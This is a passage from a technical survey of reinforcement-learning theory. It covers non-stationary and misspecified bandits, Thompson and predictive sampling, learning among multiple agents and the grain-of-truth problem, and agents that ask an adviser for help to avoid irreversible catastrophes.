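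Even a few changes in payoffs can increase an agent's regret. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) considers agents that only want a lever above some satisfactory level, and measures regret as their shortfall below that level. If a satisfactory lever exists and payoffs never change, such an agent can keep its total regret below a constant however long it plays. A single change makes this impossible in general. With L ≥ 2 periods of constant payoffs, the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order L log T, though constant regret remains possible under extra assumptions about the bandit's structure.

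### Changes the agent can predict

The bound of Besbes and colleagues describes the worst sequence of payoffs with a given V, and many sequences with the same V are much easier. Suppose two levers swap payoff probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at every step. Then V is about 0.4T, and the worst-case bound allows linear regret. But an agent that knows the levers alternate only has to learn which one started at 0.7. Each pull multiplies or divides its odds for a given lever by 7/3, so a few dozen pulls are nearly always enough.

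Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, proved a bound for Thompson sampling that takes account of this. As Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, restate it, regret over n steps, averaged over the prior, is at most of order

σ√(2nKH).

Here σ measures the noise in the payoffs (σ = ½ is enough for payoffs between 0 and 1). H is the entropy of the whole sequence of best levers, which measures how uncertain the agent is at the start about which lever will be best at each step. For fixed payoffs, H is the agent's initial uncertainty about which single lever is best.

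The alternating levers have two possible sequences, so H = ln 2 = 0.69. If we take the constant as 1, the bound is about 830 payoffs over a million steps, and it grows only as √n. The agent learns to act optimally even though the payoffs change at every step. If the levers instead swap at random, with probability 1/2,000 per step, V is about 2,000 times smaller than if they swapped every time, but the agent has to keep finding out whether they have swapped. Each step adds about 0.0043 to H, so the bound grows linearly, at about 0.066 payoffs per step.

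The growing chain also showed, for a task with delayed rewards, that change does no harm if the agent's hypotheses describe it correctly. These results are therefore evidence against the part of the 2013 claim that makes stability over time a general condition for learning, but an agent without such hypotheses does need payoffs that change slowly or rarely.

### Information that soon expires

Even with a correct prior, Thompson sampling can waste most of its pulls. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) give an example with two coins in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*. An agent earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.99. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. Before each new toss, there is a 99% chance that someone replaces the second coin with another from the bag.

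The agent knows all this, so it should always toss the first coin and earn 99 cents per step on average. One toss of the second coin reveals its type, but the coin will almost certainly be gone before the next toss. But a Thompson-sampling agent that samples each coin's current bias will draw "always heads" for the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and toss it, so it earns at most about 75 cents per step on average.

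The loss can be much larger. Suppose there are 500 coins like the second one and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads. At nearly every step, the agent draws "always heads" for at least one of the 500, so it chooses the reliable coin less than 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues show that with enough coins it earns at most 2 cents per step. By adjusting the numbers, they can bring its income arbitrarily close to zero while the best policy earns almost a dollar.

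Discounting, sliding windows and change-point detection improve the agent's estimate of the current payoffs, but the agent still explores as if that estimate would stay useful.

The example doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem of Leike and colleagues, because their agent draws a rule for the whole environment. The agent here already knows that rule completely, including how often someone replaces the coin, so if it drew a whole environment and followed the best policy for it, it would always toss the first coin. Liu and colleagues' Thompson-sampling agent draws the environment's current hidden state and acts as if that were the true state. For fixed payoffs the two procedures agree, because the hidden state is all there is to learn.

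Their alternative, predictive sampling, changes what the agent draws. At each step the agent

1. draws an entire sequence of future payoffs for every lever from its posterior;
2. calculates what each lever should pay now if that future were going to happen;
3. pulls the lever with the highest result.

In the game with two coins, a sampled future in which the second coin lands heads next gives almost no information about the coin now in play, since that coin will probably be replaced before the next toss. The second coin's calculated value stays between about 0.49 and 0.51, and the agent always tosses the first coin. If the chance of replacement before each toss were only 1%, an agent with no other information would raise its estimate from ½ to 0.995 after drawing such a future, and it would try the second coin. When payoffs never change, an infinite sampled future reveals a lever's exact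 payoff rate, so predictive sampling and ordinary Thompson sampling are equivalent.

The difference is easiest to quantify when each lever's average payoff drifts randomly around a long-run level. Predictive sampling then draws from a normal distribution with the same mean as Thompson sampling but a smaller variance. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the first lever had a long-run average of 0.65 and kept 10% of its deviation from that average from one step to the next. The second averaged 0.55 and kept 99%. By their formula, before any pulls, predictive sampling's variance is 0.7% of Thompson sampling's for the first lever and 90% for the second. Predictive sampling therefore explores almost only the second lever, because what the agent learns about it stays useful for longer.

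Over 2,000 steps, predictive sampling collected more reward than Rexp3, discounted and sliding-window upper-confidence-bound policies, and a Thompson-sampling agent that treated payoffs as fixed. The Thompson-sampling agent gradually stopped pulling the second lever. Predictive sampling pulled it more when its payoff was high, while the three forgetting methods pulled it often regardless. The comparison favours predictive sampling somewhat, because it was given the parameters of the drift, while the forgetting methods had only summary information, such as the number of changes or the total variation.

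Liu and colleagues bound the regret of predictive sampling by √(2Kσ²TΔ), where Δ is the total information that each new round of payoffs adds about later ones. In the coin game, the bound falls towards zero as the probability of replacement at each step approaches 1, because there is then nothing worth learning. If the reliable coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the bound implies that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling when the replacement probability is above 0.85. For intermediate rates of change, Δ usually grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. This is partly unavoidable, since they construct a bandit in which every policy has linear regret by their measure.

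They point out one case where their method, predictive sampling, fails to respond to how long information lasts. Suppose a lever's average payoff changes every τ steps, and the lever pays exactly its current average, without noise. A single later payoff in the sampled future then reveals that average, so at most steps predictive sampling explores as much as Thompson sampling does, whatever τ is.

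Song and colleagues narrow the target of exploration further. Their agent sets its probability of pulling each lever to maximise the expected payoff now plus σ√(2KI), where I is the information that the next payoff is expected to give about which levers will be best later. In one example, two levers have average payoffs of (0.4, 0.2) or (0.3, 0.4), and a new coin toss at every step decides which pair applies, so nothing the agent observes helps it later. Thompson sampling splits its pulls equally and earns 0.325 per step, while Song and colleagues' agent always pulls the first lever and earns 0.35.

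Another of their examples calls for more exploration than Thompson sampling provides. The agent has six levers and 100 steps. In the first 50 steps, one of the first five levers gives an average reward of 0.9. The sixth gives k/7, where k is the number of the lever that will give 3 in the second half, when all the others will give 0.5. Since k/7 is never more than 0.86, the sixth lever is never the best one in the first half, so a Thompson-sampling agent never pulls it, just as it never read the sign in front of the two doors. After the change it has to find the right lever by trial, which takes two or three wrong guesses on average, each giving 2.5 less than the right lever would. Song and colleagues' agent loses more reward in the first half because it pulls the sixth lever, but it finds out almost at once which lever to use in the second.

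Their proven bound is twice the one for Thompson sampling, so the advantage in these examples comes from the structure of the problem and does not appear in the general guarantee. The exact calculation is usually impractical because the number of possible sequences of best levers grows exponentially with the length of the run. They therefore train a model on simulated bandits to approximate this calculation over a limited number of future steps.

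### What counts as a non-stationary bandit

Most papers call a bandit non-stationary if its payoff distribution changes over time. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) show in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* that whether a bandit meets this definition can depend on how one describes it. Suppose someone replaces the second coin before every toss with one drawn at random from an equal mix of always-heads and always-tails coins. One can describe the probability of heads as jumping between 0 and 1 or as staying at ½. No sequence of tosses could distinguish the two descriptions, but under the usual definition the bandit is non-stationary in the first and stationary in the second.

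They define stationarity using only payoffs. A bandit is stationary if, for any list of pulls, the joint distribution of the results is the same no matter which distinct steps the agent makes those pulls at. The coin that someone replaces before every toss is stationary under this definition. A coin that someone replaces only occasionally is not, because two tosses in a row usually agree, while two tosses a thousand steps apart are nearly independent.

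In probability theory, a process is stationary as long as shifts in time leave its distribution unchanged, which is the sense introduced with the three coins at the start. Min and Russo point out that many bandits called non-stationary meet this condition. They say a bandit is non-stationary in this sense only if its payoffs differ over time in ways one could predict in advance, such as being lower at night.

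| Coin | Stationary under shifts in time | Stationary for Liu and colleagues | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn once from the bag and kept | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replaced before every toss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replaced with probability 0.01 before each toss | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wears with use | No | No | No, since the usual definition assumes stationarity |

The predictive-sampling paper uses a slightly different test, under which a bandit is stationary if reordering the steps doesn't change the joint distribution of all the levers' payoffs. Suppose every lever pays half the time, but all levers share one coin toss on even-numbered steps and have separate tosses on odd ones. This bandit is stationary under Liu and colleagues' 2023 definition but not under the reordering test. An agent could never notice the difference between even and odd steps, because it sees only the payoff of the lever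 it pulls.

The choice of definition affects how one measures learning. Take a lever that always pays with probability 0.8 and a coin that someone replaces before nearly every toss. An oracle that sees the current coin earns 0.9 per step, because it tosses the coin whenever it will land heads and pulls the lever otherwise. An agent that can't see the coin can earn at most about 0.8, so even an optimal agent has a regret of nearly 0.1 per step forever against this oracle. If someone replaces the coin very rarely, another standard benchmark, the single option with the best long-run average, is too low. It earns 0.8, while an optimal agent that follows the coin's changes earns nearly 0.9 and so has negative regret.

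Whether an agent "learns to act optimally" in such a bandit therefore depends on what counts as the true environment. If the true environment is the particular sequence of coins, the best policy is chosen with every replacement known in advance, and the agent's regret grows linearly when the coins keep being replaced unpredictably. If it is the rule for replacing the coins, the best policy has to infer the current coin from past tosses, as the agent does, so an agent that knows the rule and plans well has no regret.

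## Environments that contain another learner, or that the agent's model leaves out

Another learner adapts to the agent, whereas the payoffs in the changing bandits moved regardless of what the agent did. Ortega and Braun (2013) write that "nothing fundamentally changes" in this case as long as one of the agent's hypotheses captures how the environment adapts. The proofs in earlier sections support this claim. For example, the lower bound on the true hypothesis's probability holds in environments that depend on their whole history, which include opponents who learn.

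But the condition is hard to meet. A player often knows what an opponent wants but not how it learns, and a full model of the opponent would have to include the opponent's model of the player.

### Two players who take each other for coins

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins a unit from player 2 if the choices match, and player 2 wins a unit from player 1 if they differ. The game has one Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone), in which both players choose heads with probability ½.

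Ortega and Braun simulated this game with two Thompson-sampling agents over 6,000 steps. Each agent treats the other as a coin with a fixed but unknown probability of heads, and starts with a uniform prior over that probability. At each step, player 1 draws a value from its posterior and plays heads if the value is above ½ and tails if it is below. Player 2 draws from its own posterior and does the reverse. Each then updates its counts of the other's heads and tails. If player 2 begins with heads, the probability that player 1's next draw is above ½, and so that it plays heads, rises from ½ to ¾.

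Ortega and Braun show a single run in which both posterior means approach ½, and conclude that the agents converge to the Nash equilibrium. This seems true of the players' long-run shares of heads but not of their choices at a given step. As the posteriors narrow, smaller and smaller imbalances in one player's past choices are enough to make the other favour heads or tails. Suppose player 2 has played heads 2,550 times in 5,000 steps. Player 1's posterior then has a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.007, so player 1 plays heads with probability 0.92. Player 2 responds to the extra heads by playing tails more often, and after a while player 1 does too.

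By a rough calculation, these swings never die out. After n steps, the imbalance in each player's choices is of order √n. This imbalance shrinks toward zero as a share of n, but it still keeps a player's probability of heads below ¼ or above ¾ about half the time. Around step 6,000, a full swing takes about 600 to 800 steps. Neither player loses to the other on average, but an opponent who understood the method could win most rounds during a swing. The agents do not learn in the sense of the 2010 theorem, because their action probabilities never settle.

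Ortega and Braun also give a general argument for convergence. They take the relative entropy between one player's equilibrium behaviour and the other's predictions, and derive an upper bound on its expected change at each step. If the bound is negative, the predictions improve on average. But the bound includes the term −ln w, where w is the prior weight of the equilibrium hypothesis, and the argument works only if w is close to 1. The uniform prior in the simulation gives the exact value ½ a weight of zero, so the argument does not apply there.

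In matching pennies, the game that Ortega and Braun use to illustrate the argument, the predicted probability of heads lies between w/2 and 1 − w/2, so the bound can't fall below ln(2 − w). This is positive for every w less than 1, so the argument doesn't establish convergence in this game, even when w is large.

### Fictitious play and a game that cycles

Fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, uses the same model of the opponent. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Ortega and Braun describe their agents as a generalisation of it, in which a player replies to a random draw from its beliefs instead of to the observed frequencies.

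Robinson proved in 1951 that, under fictitious play, the shares of rounds in which each player chooses each action converge to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Matching pennies is such a game, so it is a favourable test of convergence.

In 1964 Shapley found a game in which the shares do not converge. In one version, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match, and player 2 earns 1 if its number is one higher than player 1's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players pick each number a third of the time.

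Suppose both players are choosing 1. Player 2 eventually moves to 2, player 1 follows, player 2 moves on to 3, and so on round the circle. Before switching, each player needs enough new evidence to outweigh an ever longer record, so each run of one number eventually lasts about 2.15 times as long as the player's previous run. A number's share of all the player's choices so far rises to about 59% by the end of its run and falls to 13% before the player returns to it, and this cycle repeats forever.

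Two Thompson-sampling agents with the corresponding prior would almost certainly end up in the same cycle. After 10,000 steps, their posterior for each share has a standard deviation of at most 0.005, so a random draw from the posterior nearly always leads to the same reply as the observed shares, except near a switch. The outcome of Ortega and Braun's simulation therefore depends on the game as well as on the agents.

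In the cycle, one of the players earns 1 at every step, so they average about ½ each, compared with ⅓ at the equilibrium. But each keeps predicting a fixed mixture while the other repeats a single number for thousands of steps. Forgetting old data, as in the changing bandits, would help a player notice a switch sooner, but the player still wouldn't predict the next one.

### A prior that contains the other learner

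Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players with a better model of one another eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In their setting, several players repeat a game whose payoffs they know, and each maximises expected reward under its beliefs. The result holds if every player's prior allows for what the others actually do, in the sense of absolute continuity used in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Giving the others' actual strategies some positive probability, a "grain of truth", is enough to meet this condition.

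It is hard for all the players to meet this condition at once. The two players in matching pennies fail it because their prior contains only coins with a fixed bias, and neither player behaves like such a coin. Adding the strategy "learn the opponent's bias and reply to it" to the class generally doesn't solve this, because the best reply to a mixture that includes this strategy is more complicated and also lies outside the class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to mixtures of its own members.

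Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some step t, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who is unsure of the opponent's t does best to cooperate until just before the opponent is likely to defect, which is also a strategy in the class. But the example covers only one known game and a narrow range of behaviour.

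A much larger class would be all strategies a computer program can follow. But if player 1 runs player 2's program to predict its next move, and player 2's program does the same with player 1's, neither program finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015.

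A program can ask a reflective oracle whether the probability that some program gives a certain output is above a number p. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. The program in the question may also use the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of printing "heads" is above ½, then prints "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, however, the program prints "heads" with probability exactly ½, so a random answer is allowed. The program is in effect playing matching pennies against a prediction of itself, and the oracle's 50/50 answer is the game's equilibrium.

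Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that programs with access to such an oracle can carry out a Bayes-optimal policy for a prior over every environment that such programs can generate. These environments include ones with other agents of the same kind. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a Bayesian agent then has a grain of truth even if its environment contains "other Bayesian agents of equal power".

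If the players don't know the rules of the game, Bayes-optimal players may still fail because they can stop exploring too early. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore use Thompson sampling. From one player's point of view, the game and the other players form one environment. If all the players are Thompson-sampling agents with access to the oracle, this environment belongs to a countable class and has positive prior weight, so the theorem on asymptotic optimality in countable classes applies to each player. For any ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best reply to the others goes to 1 over time.

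In matching pennies with a fixed discount, this rules out the ever longer swings that arose when the two players each modeled the other as a coin, because during a long swing at least one player could do much better by switching.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, returned to the problem with two of the earlier authors, Leike and Taylor. They say that the 2016 paper, which concentrated on unknown games, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. To supply one, they construct a strategy ζ that belongs to the class and satisfies

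ζ(x) ≥ c·π(x)

for every strategy π in the class and every sequence of actions x, given the same observations. The constant c > 0 may depend on π but not on x. A player who models each opponent as ζ therefore gives a grain of truth to every strategy in the class, and the player's best reply also belongs to the class. If everyone does this in a computable repeated game, play comes as close as we like to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, and stays there, with probability 1.

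Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, because an equilibrium may require random choices while a Bayes-optimal player never needs to randomise. In their construction, when two actions have exactly equal value, the player asks the oracle which to take, and the oracle may answer at random.

The strategies for both known and unknown games are also limit-computable, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to them, but in general nobody can tell how good the current approximation is. The players must share an oracle, which in effect coordinates their expectations of one another. These theorems show that mutual learning is possible in principle, but they don't give a rate or a practical method.

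Each player's opponents are still learning, so its environment is not stationary. As in the single-agent case, asymptotic optimality requires neither stability over time nor recoverability, as long as the prior contains the other learners.

### When every hypothesis is false

An agent whose prior leaves out the true environment is misspecified. If the data do not depend on the agent's actions, its posterior usually still concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, as Berk showed in 1966.

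Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and an observer considers only the values 50% and 80%. If the observer starts with even odds, then after 60 heads in 100 tosses the odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 50%. The observer becomes almost certain of a false value, though it is the better approximation of the two.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the observer considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each toss moves the log-odds up or down by 0.405 with equal probability. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 91% chance that the observer is at least 99% sure of one hypothesis, with either equally likely. The observer will later become just as sure of the other, and will keep switching between them forever.

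When an agent's actions determine which data it gets, the hypothesis closest to the truth can depend on how it acts. Esponda and Pouzo's (2016) Berk–Nash equilibrium describes the points where such an agent could settle. The agent's policy must be optimal under its beliefs, and those beliefs must give weight only to the hypotheses closest to the truth for the data that policy produces. The definition leaves open whether the agent ever reaches such a point.

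### Levers that argue against themselves

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out how a Thompson-sampling agent behaves in the simplest case, with two levers and two hypotheses. The agent resamples a hypothesis at every step. The levers' true average payoffs never change, but both hypotheses may be wrong.

In most of their simulations, hypothesis L says that the left lever pays 1 on average and the right lever −1, and hypothesis R says the reverse. All payoffs have normal noise with variance 1. If the true averages are g₁ for the left lever and g₂ for the right, each left pull changes the log-odds in favour of L by

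½[(g₁ + 1)² − (g₁ − 1)²] = 2g₁

on average, and each right pull changes them by −2g₂. The signs of these two numbers determine what happens in the long run:

| True averages (left, right) | Average evidence for L per left pull and per right pull | Long-run behaviour | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, −0.7 | +1.4, +1.4 | Settles on the left lever | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.2 | +1.2, −0.4 | Settles on one of the levers, depending on early luck | 0 or 0.4 |
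| −0.2, −0.6 | −0.4, +1.2 | Never settles | 0.1 |

The table shows three of the four cases that Dai and colleagues treat. In the other case, both hypotheses imply that the same lever is best, so the agent always pulls it, whether or not it is actually the best. The posterior then behaves as in Berk's setting.

In the first row, L is closer to the truth on both levers, so the agent becomes certain of L whatever it does. This brings zero regret only because L also gives the better lever the higher average. Suppose instead that the true averages are 0.85 for the left lever and 0.95 for the right, and the hypotheses are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.5). The agent settles on the first hypothesis because it is closer on both levers. But that hypothesis gives the left lever the higher average, so the agent keeps pulling the left lever and loses 0.1 per step forever, although the rejected hypothesis ranked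 the levers correctly.

The hypotheses in the second row are self-confirming. Both levers pay more than zero, so pulling the left lever supports L and pulling the right one supports R, and the agent collects more evidence for whichever hypothesis is ahead. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior goes to certainty in L on some runs and in R on the others. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria. By a numerical estimate, an agent that starts with even odds settles on the better lever about 77% of the time. (The 25% given by a formula in the paper's appendix is the posterior probability of L at which the average evidence changes direction. The theorem defines the chance of settling on a lever differently.)

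The levers in this example are stationary and ergodic, and the agent could correct a mistake at any step. Its long-run average reward still depends on early chance events, because those events determine which lever it stops testing. This could not happen to a Thompson-sampling agent in a bandit if it had finitely many hypotheses and one of them were true.

In the third row, the agent cannot settle on either hypothesis. L predicts a reward of 1 from the left lever, but the lever gives −0.2, which is closer to R's prediction of −1, so pulling it produces evidence against L. The same holds for the right lever and R. Once the agent trusts one hypothesis enough to act on it regularly, it collects evidence for the other. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior keeps moving through the whole range between 0 and 1, and that its distribution at late times no longer depends on its starting value.

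The log-odds have no trend in the long run, so the left lever's share x of the pulls must satisfy −0.4x + 1.2(1 − x) = 0, which gives x = 0.75. The agent therefore pulls the worse lever a quarter of the time and loses 0.4 each time. This average loss of 0.1 per step does not shrink as the agent gathers more data.

In this case the agent's beliefs are ergodic, which here means that the agent never stops changing its mind. The environment does not adapt, but the agent's data change with its choices, so it goes back and forth much like a player in matching pennies. The averages have an equilibrium. If the agent pulled the left lever 75% of the time, both hypotheses would fit equally well, and with even odds between them it would have no reason to prefer either lever. Its beliefs keep passing through even odds without staying there.

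### A firm with the wrong demand curve

Dai and colleagues apply the same analysis to a firm learning how much it can sell. True average demand at price p is ω* − βp, where β measures how strongly demand falls as the price rises. The firm has the wrong value for β and is unsure only about the intercept ω*.

Suppose true demand at price p is 12.5 − 1.5p. The firm thinks that demand falls by only one unit for each unit increase in price, and considers two possible intercepts, 12 and 8. It would charge 6 if it believed the intercept was 12, and 4 if it believed the intercept was 8. At a price of 6 it sells 3.5 units on average, while the hypotheses predict 6 and 2, so the evidence favours the low intercept and the low price. At a price of 4 it sells 6.5 units on average, while the hypotheses predict 8 and 4, so the evidence favours the high intercept and the high price. The firm therefore alternates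 between the two prices forever, spending half its time at each. Someone who saw only the prices might conclude that demand kept changing.

If the firm instead overestimates how strongly customers respond to price, this cannot happen. With true demand 7.5 − 0.5p and the same two hypotheses, sales at each price support the hypothesis under which that price is best, so the firm eventually settles on one price. A price of 6 brings in 27 per period and a price of 4 brings in 22, but a firm that has settled on 4 never learns that 6 would bring in more.

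The endless switching also depends on having only two hypotheses. Suppose the first firm also considers a third intercept, 10, for which the best price is 5. This hypothesis is the closest to the truth at all three prices, so the firm settles on it and charges 5. It then sells exactly the 5 units it expects, so it never sees evidence against its wrong idea of how customers respond to price. The result is a Berk–Nash equilibrium with a revenue of 25, which is more than the 23.5 the firm averaged while switching but less than the 26.04 it would earn at the best possible price, about 4.17.

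For any finite number of hypotheses, Dai and colleagues describe the agent's beliefs by a vector of log-odds. Each hypothesis has a recommended action, and taking that action moves the vector in some average direction. The overall drift is the posterior-weighted average of these directions. If no weighting makes them cancel, then at late times the agent gives almost no weight to at least one hypothesis. If some weighting cancels them, the outcome depends on whether the drift near that weighting pushes the beliefs back towards it or away from it. The conditions Dai and colleagues give for each outcome are sufficient but not necessary, and they leave open whether more irregular behaviour can occur.

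They also calculate how likely the directions would be to cancel if misspecification were random. When the components of the directions are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that some weighting of M hypotheses makes the directions cancel is 2^(1−M), or 1 in 512 for ten hypotheses. An agent with many false hypotheses will therefore usually discard most of them, but two remaining hypotheses that undermine each other are enough to keep it switching forever.

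## Asking for help where mistakes cannot be undone

The proof that every agent can fail at the two doors assumes that the choice is irreversible and that the agent has no safe way to learn about it. Most of the regret bounds so far rule out irreversible mistakes. Other researchers allow these traps but give the agent an adviser (some papers say "mentor"), who chooses an action whenever the agent asks. Asymptotically optimal agents have to try everything, including traps, but an agent with an adviser can learn about a trap without entering it.

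Suppose an agent has to pass through 1,000 rooms, each with a red door and a blue door. One door is safe, giving a reward of 1 and leading to the next room. The other leads to a pit, where the agent gets no reward for the rest of the run. The agent can ask an adviser for help, and the adviser then opens the safe door for it.

If the same colour is safe in every room, the agent needs to ask only once to collect all 1,000 rewards. An agent that has to guess the colour collects 500 on average.

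If a separate coin toss decides the safe colour in each room, an answer is useful only in the room where the agent asked. An agent with 100 questions does best to use them in the first 100 rooms. After that it collects one more reward on average before it falls, for a total of about 101 out of 1,000. With 990 questions it still has to guess ten times, and it gets through all the rooms in only one run out of 1,024.

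An adviser can therefore make up for the agent's inability to undo mistakes only if the agent can apply an answer beyond the situation in which it asked. The agent also needs a rule for when to ask, because an ordinary Thompson-sampling agent would ignore the adviser, as it ignored the sign at the two doors.

### Handing over actions that might be fatal

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, added such a rule to posterior sampling. The agent has a list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both a Markov decision process with finitely many states and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent draws a new hypothesis from the list every T steps and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser might take that action in the present state. Otherwise, it hands the decision to the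 adviser and observes what the adviser does.

The adviser must be what Kosoy calls ε-sane. In every state, it never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. The first requirement makes anything the adviser might do safe. The second ensures that the agent can find the best policy by watching the adviser, even if the adviser usually does something worse.

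Suppose that, in the rooms with one safe colour, the agent draws the hypothesis that red is safe. Under the other hypothesis the adviser would never open a red door, so the agent lets the adviser make the first choice. That choice shows which colour is safe, and the agent never needs to ask again.

The agent cannot keep asking forever, because each question is expected to reduce its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. When it asks about the action it wanted to take, hypotheses with a total probability of at least η imply that the adviser takes this action with probability above ε, and others with a total of at least η imply that the adviser never takes it. The answer shifts probability between the two groups. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, where N is the number of hypotheses, and each question removes an amount of order ηε on average. With four hypotheses, two actions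 and ε = η = 0.1, Kosoy's proof implies that the agent asks at most about 365 questions on average over an endless run. The agent may also discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of up to η(N − 1), or 30% here. Lowering η to 0.01 reduces this to 3% but raises the limit to about 3,650 questions.

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy followed from the start, with a discount factor of γ per step, so H = 1/(1 − γ) serves as the length of the run. With suitable choices of η and T, the total regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of questions is of order H^(1/4). If H is 10,000 times as large, the agent asks about ten times as many questions and its average regret per step falls to about a tenth. An agent that always asked would lack this guarantee, because the adviser may act optimally only a small share of the time.

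The result holds for every hypothesis on the list, but the bound is large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and the unknown constant taken as 1, the bound on average regret stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until H reaches about 28 million steps. The designer must also choose η and T in advance for a particular γ.

### Planning for the worst plausible environment

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows any countable class of environments that contains the true one, as does the 2016 theorem on Thompson sampling. Its agent also keeps a posterior over a countable class of policies that the adviser might be following.

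This agent ranks the environments by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a number β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. Suppose the agent gives "red is safe" a probability of 0.96. With β = 0.95, it considers only that environment and opens the red door, with a 4% chance of falling into the pit. With β = 0.97, it considers both environments. Either door might now lead to the pit, so the worst-case value is zero whichever door it opens, and the agent asks for help.

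The agent also asks for help in less desperate situations, because a pessimistic agent acting alone might never discover anything better. It samples an environment and an adviser policy from its posteriors and calculates that policy's value in that environment. It asks for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the adviser's and the probability of asking goes to zero, though the proof gives no rate. As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's current history, so an agent already in the pit would still satisfy the guarantee.

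A second theorem deals with the pit. Take any event E that a program within certain limits of time and memory can detect from the history. Let w be the prior probability of a twin environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Then the probability that the agent's own action ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w.

The evidence cannot change the ratio of the two probabilities until E happens, as with the twins in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. The twin's probability is unlikely to fall far, by the same martingale argument that gave the truth's probability a lower bound under Thompson sampling. While the twin's probability stays above 1 − β, the agent must consider the twin, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks for help.

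Unlike AIXI under the dogmatic prior, this agent does not have to follow one policy forever, because once the adviser has caused an event without disaster, the agent can rule out the twin environment in which that event leads to disaster.

The designers do not have to describe E or even be able to recognise it. But if the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to keep the risk at 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the adviser act for a while first, so that the agent starts by assigning a much higher probability to the true environment.

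A very cautious agent can still outperform its adviser. In one example, the adviser tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives a reward of ½. For any β, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Both of these agents need a prior that contains the truth and a posterior they can compute. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider this unrealistic in many settings and use distances between situations instead. At each step, the agent receives an input x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks an adviser for help. Its payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never observes these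 payoffs and learns only from what the adviser does.

Write π(x) for the adviser's action at x. The main assumption, which they call local generalization, is that for some constant L, all inputs x and x′ and every step t,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

In other words, the adviser's action in a similar situation is almost as safe here as the one the adviser would take here.

This is not enough by itself. The 2024 paper proves that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent's worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even when the adviser is perfectly safe. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over 10,000 short sections of a line, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps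 has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The adviser's policy must therefore also belong to a known class simple enough to learn. One version of this condition requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. This version also requires that the inputs not concentrate too heavily in any small region. Suppose each room has a dial, and the adviser goes left when the reading is below some fixed threshold and right otherwise. The class of such policies has VC dimension 1, because no threshold makes the adviser go right at a lower reading and left at a higher one.

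Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a simpler form of the algorithm. At each step the agent

1. chooses a proposed action at random, giving more weight to policies that have agreed with the adviser's past answers;
2. asks if no earlier question within a distance r received that action as its answer;
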